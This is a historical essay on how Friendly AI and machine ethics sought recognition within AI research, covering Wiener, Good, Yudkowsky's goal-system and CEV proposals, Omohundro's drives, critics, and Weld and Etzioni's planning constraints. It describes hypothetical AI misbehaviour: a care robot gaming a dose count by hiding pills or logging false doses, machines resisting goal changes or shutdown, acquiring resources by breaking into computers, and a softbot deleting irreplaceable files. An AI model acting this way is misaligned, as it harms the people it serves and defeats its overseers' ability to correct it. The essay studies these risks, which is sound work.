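# How Friendly AI and machine ethics sought recognition as research areas within artificial intelligence

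## Friendly AI, machine ethics and what counts as a recognised research area

Friendly AI and machine ethics are two lines of research on how intelligent machines should behave and how to build machines that do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher without a university post, coined the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals reliably benefit humanity, and also used it for the study of how to build one. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he helped found in 2000 that was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that consider ethics when they act. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it over the same years within established AI conferences, including those of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the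 field's main scientific society in the United States. Both groups had to persuade AI researchers that their subject belonged to AI.

The profession's public position on these matters changed considerably between 2009 and 2015. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel of leading researchers, reported that its members favoured telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes of AI were. In 2015 many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Selman later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the main reason for the change was that machine perception had finally started to work. This is one participant's account, but if it is right, the change was due in large part to progress in the technology, and the people who had argued for safety research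 since 2000 can claim only part of the credit.

### Four terms and a care robot

"Friendly AI", "machine ethics", "alignment" and "AI safety" refer to different problems, although writers often use them as near-synonyms. If a care-home robot reminds an elderly patient to take her heart medicine and she refuses, the robot can drop the matter, remind her again in an hour or call a nurse.

A researcher in machine ethics asks what a robot should do when a patient refuses medication, and on what principle. The patient has a right to decide about her own treatment, but a missed dose may injure her. A doctor can enter how much harm a missed dose could cause and how many hours it would take. The robot then leaves the patient alone while the likely harm is small, and calls the nurse once the harm outweighs the intrusion. Researchers built a prototype along these lines in the 2000s. Such a system doesn't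 need unusual intelligence, and the robot faces the dilemma however limited its other abilities are.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and it has been the usual technical term since about 2015. If designers want a patient to be healthy but train a robot to maximise the number of doses it records her as taking, it may learn to pester her until she gives in, hide pills in her food or record doses she never swallowed. Each of these raises the count but defeats the designers' purpose. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The definition leaves open whose values these are, so a robot that overrules every patient because the management wants it to is aligned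 with the management, even though many ethicists would say that it behaves badly.

Friendly AI concerns a far more powerful version of the same machine. In this version, the robot's software has become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do, and it can rewrite its own program. It might then become a superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, and the staff could no longer count on correcting it. The designers must choose goals that are good for people in general and build the system so that it keeps those goals every time it rewrites itself. The kind of mistake that harms one patient in the heart medicine case could, in a superintelligence, pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

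AI safety, the broadest of the four terms, is research on preventing harm from AI systems, whatever the cause. A faulty camera that leads the robot to confuse two patients is a safety problem, and so is an intruder who changes the prescriptions, though neither raises an ethical dilemma or a doubt about the robot's goals. The term largely replaced "Friendly AI", but its scope remains in dispute. Some people reserve it for the most extreme dangers, while others include every accident and misuse. Burden avoids the ambiguity by using "AI existential safety" to mean the prevention of risks from AI comparable to human extinction or worse. The dispute complicates any history of acceptance, since a researcher who says in a survey that AI safety matters may be thinking of faulty cameras and consider superintelligence a fantasy.

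### Warnings before there was a field

The underlying worries are decades older than either research programme. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out several of them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He began with checkers programs that learned from past games and could already outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this as evidence against the belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them.

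Wiener saw two dangers. The first was that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so the people who could switch it off do not know that they should. The second was that a machine may follow its instructions literally, with results nobody wanted. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production. A machine that learned to conduct nuclear war from a war game could win on points while losing the country, if the rules of the game did not match what the nation wanted. He concluded that people who give a task to a fast machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a concern now known as the alignment problem. Wiener also held that human understanding of machines should keep pace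 with their performance, which comes close to a demand for research, although he proposed no research programme.

The second idea, runaway improvement, came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

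Much of the later disagreement goes back to this short argument. The conclusion that better machines are possible follows readily enough from the definition, but an explosion also requires that each improvement does not make the next so much harder that progress levels off. The condition about docility is peculiar too, since people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would not help if it were not docile to begin with. Good himself was hopeful, and his opening sentence says that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His paper's section headings cover the value of such machines, the representation of meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells, but none concerns control. Yudkowsky and others later took the same argument as a reason for caution.

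The phrase "machine ethics" came from M. Mitchell Waldrop, a science journalist writing in AAAI's magazine. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) opened with the novelist Isaac Asimov, who had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers and had given his fictional robots three laws as engineering safeguards. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so the profession ought to think openly about what those values are. He called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He saw a possible technique in programs that guide their reasoning with a hierarchy of goals, some of which might be ethical. He expected that stating the ethical goals precisely would be the hard part, and it is still hard.

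By 1987, these ideas had appeared in a leading scientific journal, a technical series on computing and the magazine of the main AI society. Burden nonetheless describes most thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative and dates the first formal work on existential safety to the decade that followed. The early publications gave the subject readers but did not create a community of researchers who built on one another's results.

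### Signs of recognition

Recognition of a topic as a research area can be judged by what institutions and individuals do, because no authority declares it. Six kinds of evidence can be checked.

| Sign | Evidence to look for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed venues | AI journals and conferences accept papers on the subject | The reviewers may belong to a small circle of sympathisers |
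| Textbook treatment | Standard AI textbooks explain the problem to students | An author can describe an idea without endorsing it |
| University posts | Departments hire people to work on the subject and to train doctoral students | A single donor can pay for an entire centre |
| Research grants | Public agencies or foundations fund projects in open competition | The funder may care about one application and little about the field |
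| Endorsement | Researchers who made their names elsewhere in AI support the work in public | A signature costs little, and people sign the same text for different reasons |
| Surveys of the profession | A broad sample of AI researchers rates the problem as important | Answers vary with the wording and with who replies |

Machine ethics and Friendly AI each had some signs of recognition but lacked others. Machine ethics had an AAAI symposium in 2005 and some support from the US National Science Foundation, but in 2007 its advocates still listed convincing the AI community among their main challenges. Friendly AI had fewer symposia, but the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described Yudkowsky's proposal in its 2009 edition. At the time, the main organisation working on Friendly AI was a small nonprofit outside the universities.

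The signs of recognition also differ in how much commitment they require. A department that creates a permanent post gives up a post in another subject, and a doctoral student risks several years on the subject's future. People can sign a letter or answer a survey without committing to change what they work on. Posts and competitive grants are therefore stronger evidence that a profession has made room for a subject. Letters and surveys are better evidence of opinion, which may well come first and make the posts possible.

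Researchers can accept a problem while rejecting the name, the people or the forecast that came with it. Members of the 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur, but still thought it worthwhile to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Whether this counts as recognition of Friendly AI depends on how much of the original programme has to survive. Burden's description of the subject as maturing into a rigorous academic discipline may be accurate, but he researches it himself, and insiders' judgements need support from people with no stake in the outcome.

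### Two ways to call AI a matter of public safety

People who wanted AI researchers to take AI safety seriously often presented it as protection of the public, comparing AI with bridges, nuclear reactors or medicines. This public-safety framing has two forms, which require very different things of researchers.

In the engineering form of the argument, an AI system is badly built unless its makers have shown that it is safe. Civil engineers study why bridges may collapse as part of building them well, rather than leaving the subject to philosophers. On this view, the maker of the care robot needs good evidence of what it will do when a patient refuses her medicine, including in cases that nobody tried in the laboratory, before the job is finished. AI researchers who accept the argument have to change their methods. They must specify what a system should never do, test for rare failures as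 well as average performance, and perhaps give up a capable technique because nobody can explain its results. These changes take time and reduce researchers' prestige in a field that rewards better performance. The researchers still decide, however, what counts as adequate evidence.

Under the regulatory form, government should fund, supervise or restrict AI work to protect the public. Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, took this position in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, his contribution to a symposium on machine ethics. In it, he called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. For the care robot, an agency might inspect the design and have the power to forbid its sale. Researchers who agree to this accept that people outside the profession may overrule them. Few scientists object to public funding, the mildest version,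 but a power to license or halt research affects their freedom to choose what to work on. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before anyone else did. Horvitz and Selman recalled that molecular biologists met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA amid a recent moratorium on that research.

A researcher can accept the first form and reject the second because officials know too little about AI to supervise it. Someone who doubts that companies will hold themselves to any standard unless forced to can take the reverse position. In practice the two forms depend on each other, because an inspector needs a test to apply and a company under commercial pressure needs a reason to run it. The difference between them also narrows where nobody yet knows how to show that a system is safe. Bridge engineers can calculate loads, but the designers of a learning machine may understand its workings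 only after the fact, as Wiener feared. A strict demand for evidence of safety before such a machine is used could therefore amount to a ban, even if the people making the demand think of it purely as good engineering.

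## The Singularity Institute and the first Friendly AI programme, 2000–2012

### From building AI to making it safe

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky was twenty, and Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the work. The name refers to the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change faster than people can follow.

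In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described how his view had changed. At sixteen he made what he called a philosophical blunder about morality, which led him to think that any self-improving program that was powerful enough would be friendly without further effort. He acknowledged the problem only at twenty, at about the time the institute opened. His first question then was what would happen if the programmers got the machine's goals wrong at the first attempt, since a machine with fixed goals would prevent anyone from changing them.

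The institute's purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's views. As late as 2004 he described a project that would find money and people, solve the safety problem and start a superintelligence before anyone else built one carelessly. Burden finds no clear date when the institute stopped trying to build such a system and turned to safety alone. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and concentrated on risk. By 2010 Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

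Several things kept this work outside universities. Yudkowsky had no degree, and few AI departments at the time worked on general intelligence, let alone its dangers. He also revised his ideas faster than journals publish. In 2004 he complained that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking when it came out. Much of the discussion took place on a mailing list, SL4, where Yudkowsky explained points of theory to whoever asked. He also did not see academic researchers as natural allies. When people asked him about terrorists programming an AI, he answered that he worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who were more likely to build one first. Working outside universities let the institute study a subject that no department would have funded, but it also meant that its theories could circulate without having to pass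 peer review.

### A goal system with Friendliness at the top

The institute's first full proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out in June 2001. Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to any AI able to make real-world plans, including one far beyond human ability. He ruled out every safeguard that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would stop working as the machine improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force, so its safety had to come from the design of its goals.

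The design starts from the difference between a supergoal, which the machine values for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it values only as a means. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine rates the predicted result of action A at 23.75 and the result of not doing A at 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If new information then reduces A's estimated advantage to 10.06, the value of E automatically falls to 8.35, because it derives entirely from the value of A.

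In a Friendly AI, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The machine values improving its own program because a more capable Friendly AI would do more good, and a commercial system would value carrying out its users' requests for a similar reason. Yudkowsky stressed that Friendliness doesn't overrule the other goals, because a plan that leads away from Friendliness has no value to begin with. If the care robot's software worked this way, it would value reminding the patient about her medicine only while it predicted that the reminder would do her good.

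He warned programmers who wanted the machine to spend most of its time on self-improvement not to make that a second supergoal with a high value, because the machine would then pursue it even where it did harm. He advised them instead to ask themselves why they wanted the machine to improve, and to give it that reason as the link between self-improvement and its original supergoal.

This specifies how value passes through the system but not what Friendliness is. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a comic dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of them. The programmer then tries to patch the AI so that its real goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied with anything. His satisfaction was supposed to indicate that the goals were right, but the AI pursued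 the satisfaction itself.

### Goals as hypotheses

A better definition might avoid these two disasters, but Yudkowsky expected any definition to contain mistakes, so the programmers would have to be able to correct it. A machine that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop them. For example, suppose a machine has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it resists, but only two if it complies. The machine judges these outcomes by the goals it has now, so it resists, even without pride or a fear of death.

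His remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the machine treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Because the programmers know something about real Friendliness, the machine would treat what they type as evidence about it. A correction would then make the machine's description more accurate, so the machine would have a reason to seek it.

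The care robot can illustrate one such correction, using the numbers in the 2001 text. Suppose the robot has begun hiding refused pills in the patient's food, and its software gives a 90% probability that this practice is Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them by whether the practice is Friendly and how the programmers respond.

| | Programmers approve | Programmers object | Programmers are silent | Total |
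|---|---|---|---|---|
| The practice is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| The practice is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The programmers object. Only 9,009 of the 100,000 worlds contain an objection, and the practice is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. The objection therefore raises the probability that hiding pills is unFriendly from 10% to 9,000 divided by 9,009, or 99.90%, and the robot stops. Silence would have slightly raised the probability that the practice is Friendly, from 90% to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about harm.

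The result depends almost entirely on the smallest number in the table, which assumes that programmers wrongly object to a Friendly practice only once in ten thousand cases. If they did so once in ten, 9,000 of the Friendly worlds would also contain an objection, and after hearing the same sentence the robot would put the odds that the practice was Friendly at fifty-fifty. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the figures, though he chose their proportions deliberately.

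The same uncertainty gives the machine a reason to keep listening to its programmers, who are its best chance of finding out where its current description of Friendliness is wrong. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting that description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly.

Yudkowsky saw that the machine's trust in its programmers was circular, because its belief that they were reliable also came from them. He thought this was acceptable as long as their statements kept proving true. But if the machine had independent grounds to assign a 0.2% probability that they were badly deluded, no amount of reassurance from them could raise its confidence in anything they said above 99.8%. If it caught them lying about something basic, that might invalidate nearly everything they had taught it.

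For such crises he proposed a further layer, which he called causal validity semantics. The machine would examine how it came to have its goals and treat any accidents in that process as errors. If it meant to type "friendly" and a stray "q" got in, it would delete the "q". A programmer's slip or a mistake in the whole design would be the same sort of accident, and the machine should correct it by working out what its makers were trying to do.

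The 2001 text anticipated a good deal in its reasoning about machines that plan, but it was much weaker as engineering. Yudkowsky described how beliefs and values should depend on one another but gave no program that had such beliefs, and he relied on his own untested theory of general intelligence. To get from a typed sentence to knowledge of real Friendliness, a machine would also need to understand already what programmers are and what they intend. Later technical work suggests that correction is harder than he supposed. Burden describes a 2015 study by Soares and colleagues of an AI with a shutdown button. If the designers assign too little value to shutdown, the system resists it, and if they assign too much, it provokes them into pressing the button. Making the system indifferent to shutdown encourages reckless gambles. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that his younger self had not come close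 to getting the theory right, and he later described most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2001 design explained how a machine might learn from its programmers what Friendliness is, but it left them to decide what to teach. Yudkowsky took up that question in 2004 and separated three tasks: keeping a goal intact while the machine rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and ensuring that the goal as written doesn't lead the machine to destroy humanity. He considered the third the hardest. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as his answer to the second, and warned that people would argue about that task too much because it was the easiest to argue about.

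Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. He added that Fred might also choose differently if he had longer to think, and might have desires that he would rather not have, such as a hatred that makes him want to kill someone although he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Fred would also develop alongside other people, so the machine has to predict how people would influence one another as they learned and argued.

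CEV applies this to everyone. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. In judging agreement, it would consider how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to heed a "no" more readily than a "yes". For example, if people's distant future selves prized cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, though it might justify protecting the cheesecakes that exist.

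The proposal was meant to remove the need for programmers to write down the right moral principles. Yudkowsky thought that any short list would omit most of what people care about, so a machine told to prevent harm might do so by taking away everyone's liberty. A list would also preserve the errors of the people who wrote it. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the country in 2000, including changes that their descendants regard as moral progress, and he expected the present generation's values to look no better to later generations. Under CEV, the programmers' opinions would count for no more than anyone else's, which he hoped would give people less reason to fight over who built the machine. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were against the scheme, the machine would replace itself with something else or shut down.

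Yudkowsky left the central mechanism undefined. The machine takes in knowledge about Fred, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Burden asks how much agreement would be enough and finds no answer, though he reads CEV as a design philosophy more than a plan for implementation. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on a site for followers of Yudkowsky's work, lists as one of the main problems the possibility that human values do not converge. Yudkowsky had doubts too. Infants and people with dementia have volitions, but extrapolating from an infant's mind alone might not lead to anything human. Two reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final results. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or veto the predicted outcome, then wondered whether anyone could judge a future that was bound to be shocking even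 if it was good.

Two days after finishing the CEV essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He withdrew the rules about weighing agreement from the starting procedure, left them in the text to show that he was still working on it, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AGI on a complicated target, which moved it far from anything a laboratory could try.

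### The argument for a wider readership

The institute next made its case in a more conventional setting, an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. One of its editors was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted his chapter in August 2006, and it came out as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

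He opened with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. They picture a machine as a kind of person and expect it to be grateful, resentful or ambitious, although those traits come from human evolution. There are far more possible minds than human ones, and a designer who relies on human intuition will guess wrong about most of them.

Yudkowsky next considered how fast self-improvement might be, and compared it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. If each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction dies away, but if it triggers slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. A small change in an AI's ability to improve itself could likewise make the difference between years of slow progress and a sudden leap, and researchers might get no warning they would recognise.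 The comparison shows that an abrupt change is possible in a process of this kind, but not that AI research is such a process, so the gap in Good's original argument remains.

Yudkowsky then distinguished philosophical failure, in which designers build what they intended but their intention was bad, from technical failure, in which they build something other than what they intended. He illustrated technical failure with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the test photographs, but the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and it had learned to recognise the weather instead. He applied the same criticism to Hibbard's proposal to train machines on happy human faces, which he thought a superintelligence could satisfy by making vast numbers of tiny smiling pictures.

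The positive half of the title refers to the possibility that a superintelligence that worked as intended could help people deal with every other danger in the book. Yudkowsky therefore did not want to stop AI, but he wanted the theory of Friendliness to be ready first. He also preferred strategies that a single capable group could carry out to those that needed most countries, or everyone, to cooperate. He had shown the same preference in 2001, when he listed regulation and relinquishment among policies with negative effects and selective support for Friendly AI among those with positive ones. Of the two public-safety framings, the institute adopted the engineering one, proposing a very strict standard, and wanted little to do with the regulatory one.

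Russell and Norvig cited the chapter when they described Friendly AI in their textbook, which brought it to readers the earlier texts had not reached. In the passage, which Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes, they present the challenge as mechanism design, a branch of economics concerned with rules that produce good results from self-interested behaviour. They write that designers should expect flaws in their own work and changes in the machine, and should build in checks and balances. This is close to the 2001 idea of correctable goals, in language that a computer science student would know.

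### Omohundro's drives

Stephen Omohundro, a physicist by training who had taught computer science at the University of Illinois, made a shorter argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, unless their designers take precautions.

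His example was a robot that only plays chess. It rates each possible future by how much good chess it will play there. It would play none if somebody switched it off, so it has reason to prevent that. More computing power and a better program would help it find better moves, so it has reason to improve its program and to acquire more computing power, perhaps by breaking into other machines. It would play less chess if somebody changed its goal to draughts, so it has reason to protect its goal. Burden lists the resulting drives as self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, resistance to changes of goal, and the acquisition of resources. None of these is specific to chess, and a robot that collected stamps or looked after patients would have the same reasons.

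The argument applies only to a system that chooses its actions by their predicted consequences and understands enough of the world to see that people might switch it off. A chess program that considers only board positions has no such drives. Burden questions more broadly whether an AGI would maximise any single quantity, since people are generally intelligent without obviously doing so. Omohundro also described the drives as tendencies that designers can counteract, which is a milder claim than saying that disaster is likely.

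Part of the reasoning was already in *Creating Friendly AI*, where the machine with three supergoals resists the loss of one. But it was Omohundro's version that Bostrom developed into what he called instrumental convergence, and that became a standard step in academic arguments about AI risk. The form of Omohundro's paper probably explains much of its influence. Readers could understand the argument in an hour, using only the idea of an agent that maximises expected value, which economists and AI researchers already used. They had to learn Yudkowsky's vocabulary and theory of intelligence before they could assess *Creating Friendly AI*.

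Yudkowsky proposed a solution, and a reader who doubted any major part of his design had little reason to adopt the rest. Omohundro described a problem that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on any account of human values, so people who disagreed about both could still try to build a machine that would let its operators switch it off.

### Goertzel's "scary idea"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who took the subject seriously, such as Ben Goertzel. He was trying to build AGI himself, had helped organise the conference where Omohundro spoke, and had been the institute's director of research. In 2001 he had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

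Goertzel's blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) disputed the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a demonstrably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. He said he could find no rigorous statement of the argument, so he tried to reconstruct it. In his reconstruction, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are also complicated and fragile, so a machine with almost the right values could still be disastrous, and it might improve itself too fast for anyone to correct the error.

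He objected to the first step, arguing that engineers don't draw minds at random but build particular systems for human purposes and can teach them among people. He doubted that values are so fragile that getting them slightly wrong would be a catastrophe, and he thought it was probably impossible to prove that a machine acting in the real world was safe. He wanted researchers to build modest AGI systems, study how their goals develop, and base a theory of AGI ethics on what they found.

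The institute's short paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues from the same year stated its general case. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, replied more directly in 2012 by publishing a long dialogue with Goertzel. He defended the danger partly by appealing to convergent subgoals, an argument that does not assume a mind picked at random. Even a carefully built machine with an ordinary goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This repairs the first step of the argument as Goertzel reconstructed it, but does not answer his practical objection. If nobody can work out a theory of safe AGI without experience of real systems, requiring the theory first means waiting indefinitely.

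Goertzel thought AGI could be dangerous. In 2012 he suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back more dangerous AI until people understood the problem better. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to build a Friendly AI, so he and the institute disagreed mostly about how likely disaster was and what to do in the meantime.

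### Karnofsky's critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he did not recommend donating to the institute. He posted the piece on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Karnofsky agreed that reducing existential risk was a worthy cause, but he objected to the institute's argument and to the organisation itself.

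He thought that an AGI designed to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous even if its designers believed they had proved it safe, because a single mistaken assumption could lead to disaster. He thought what he called tool AI would be safer. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A far more intelligent program might work the same way, displaying answers without acting on the world. If so, the institute had neglected an approach that could make its whole research programme unnecessary.

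Karnofsky found that the institute had few impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise and few achievements that an outsider could check. He thought the staff claimed, without evidence, to be unusually rational and did too little to expose their ideas to criticism. He also pointed to weak management, citing a large theft of the institute's funds.

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a safe tool because its designers can state exactly what makes a route good and a driver can understand the result. A program that planned how to cure a disease would have to choose among plans with countless side effects and select which of those effects to report. Choosing well would require a model of what people care about, so its designers would still face the problem of Friendliness. He added that the institute's failure to discuss tool AI was hardly a sign of negligence, since it was not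 an obvious idea that everyone else in the field was recommending. Yudkowsky showed that a tool could mislead its users, but not that it would be as dangerous as a machine that acts on its own conclusions, and Karnofsky needed only the weaker claim that tools deserved serious study.

Muehlhauser, the institute's director, responded to the criticism of the organisation. He accepted that much of it was fair for the institute's earlier years, and listed recent improvements in planning, bookkeeping and the number of papers on their way to publication. He did not base his defence on the claim that scientists ignored the institute out of prejudice.

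### What stood in the way

The obstacles to acceptance occurred together, so nobody can measure their effects separately, but a few comparisons help. Goertzel had no objection to transhumanism (the movement that hopes to enhance human abilities through technology), cared little about academic manners and had once worked with the institute, yet he rejected its central claim. The content of the argument was therefore an obstacle in its own right, at least for people building AGI, who would have had to pause their projects to comply with it.

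Scholars took up Omohundro's worrying conclusion about goal-seeking machines, though his premises were close to Yudkowsky's, which suggests that content was not all that mattered. But Omohundro also had a doctorate and a former university post, wrote briefly and promised less, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of credentials and presentation. Yudkowsky's own record is a better test of presentation, because he lacked a degree throughout. The textbook cited his Oxford chapter, which had academic editors and a recognised publisher, but not his long manual of 2001. This single citation is weak evidence that the form of publication mattered.

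The early texts were demanding to read. *Creating Friendly AI* is more than 270 pages long, including a glossary of over forty pages, and it contains passages from fantasy novels and invented pronouns for the AI. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky claimed that only the Singularity Institute had tried to address the possibility that an AI's makers might later regret their moral choices. He called people who might build AI without solving this problem "meddling dabblers". Researchers who thought he was describing them had little reason to keep reading, and those who continued could not easily tell which parts he still believed.

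Its association with transhumanism probably made the institute somewhat less respectable, though it also brought money and an audience. From 2006 the institute held an annual Singularity Summit, first at Stanford University, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Despite this association, prominent roboticists such as Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun spoke at the summits. In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and took the name MIRI the following month.

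## Machine ethics enters AI conferences and journals, 1994–2011

### A First Law for software agents

Six years before the Singularity Institute opened, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, took a related worry to AAAI's main conference. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they asked how a program could obey orders without doing harm along the way. The title refers to the first of Asimov's three laws, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

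Weld and Etzioni considered and rejected more ambitious methods. The agent could rank every possible state of the world by how good it is, but it would then have to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would examine every plan. It could also prove each action harmless before taking it, but that would take too long. They instead added two kinds of constraint to an ordinary planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

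The first constraint, "dont-disturb", protects a condition C. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that is true at the start is still true after each action. For example, a user might require that every document is either on backup tape or still on the disk. The agent need not repair existing violations. If the user wants a colleague's files kept private and one is already public, the agent may leave that file alone, but it must not expose another. The constraints therefore can never contradict one another. If one protects a condition and another protects its opposite, the agent leaves things as it found them.

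Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- It can disavow the effect, if the effect was already true at the start and the action changes nothing.
- It can confront the effect, if the harm occurs only in certain circumstances and the plan can prevent those circumstances.
- It can evade the conflict by making another part of the constraint true.
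- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

If the softbot considers deleting a file called paper.tex, the planner can't disavow the deletion because the file exists, and it can't confront the effect because deleting always removes a file. It must either back the file up first or free the space in some other way. If it can do neither, the agent refuses the order because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal.

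The second constraint, "restore", is weaker. The agent may break the condition while it works but must restore it by the end, unless that would defeat the user's goal. For instance, an agent that decompresses files to search old mail should compress them again afterwards. The planner solves the task first and adds the cleanup steps later, so it sometimes chooses a plan that needs cleanup when one that doesn't was available.

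This scheme can check an action for harm quickly, which was one of its main attractions. But Weld and Etzioni assumed an agent that knows everything relevant about the starting situation, is the only cause of change and can predict the result of every action. A robot on a highway meets none of these conditions. Somebody also has to list in advance what counts as harm. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and described their constraints as an illustration of the technical issues. They offered little on the second half of Asimov's law. An agent that tried to stop people from harming themselves would probably annoy its users, and it might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers.

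"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had a credible means of making them safe. It was an early example of framing public safety as an engineering problem. The argument appealed to researchers' own interest in seeing their inventions used and did not ask them to accept outside supervision.

### From a journal article to a Cambridge volume

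In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published an article on artificial moral agents in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence to morality. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with no clue to which is which. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance would explain. In a comparative version, the interrogator says which of the two behaved less morally, and the machine passes if it is not chosen significantly more often than the person. Allen, Wallach and Smit acknowledged in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that matching human behaviour may be too low a standard.

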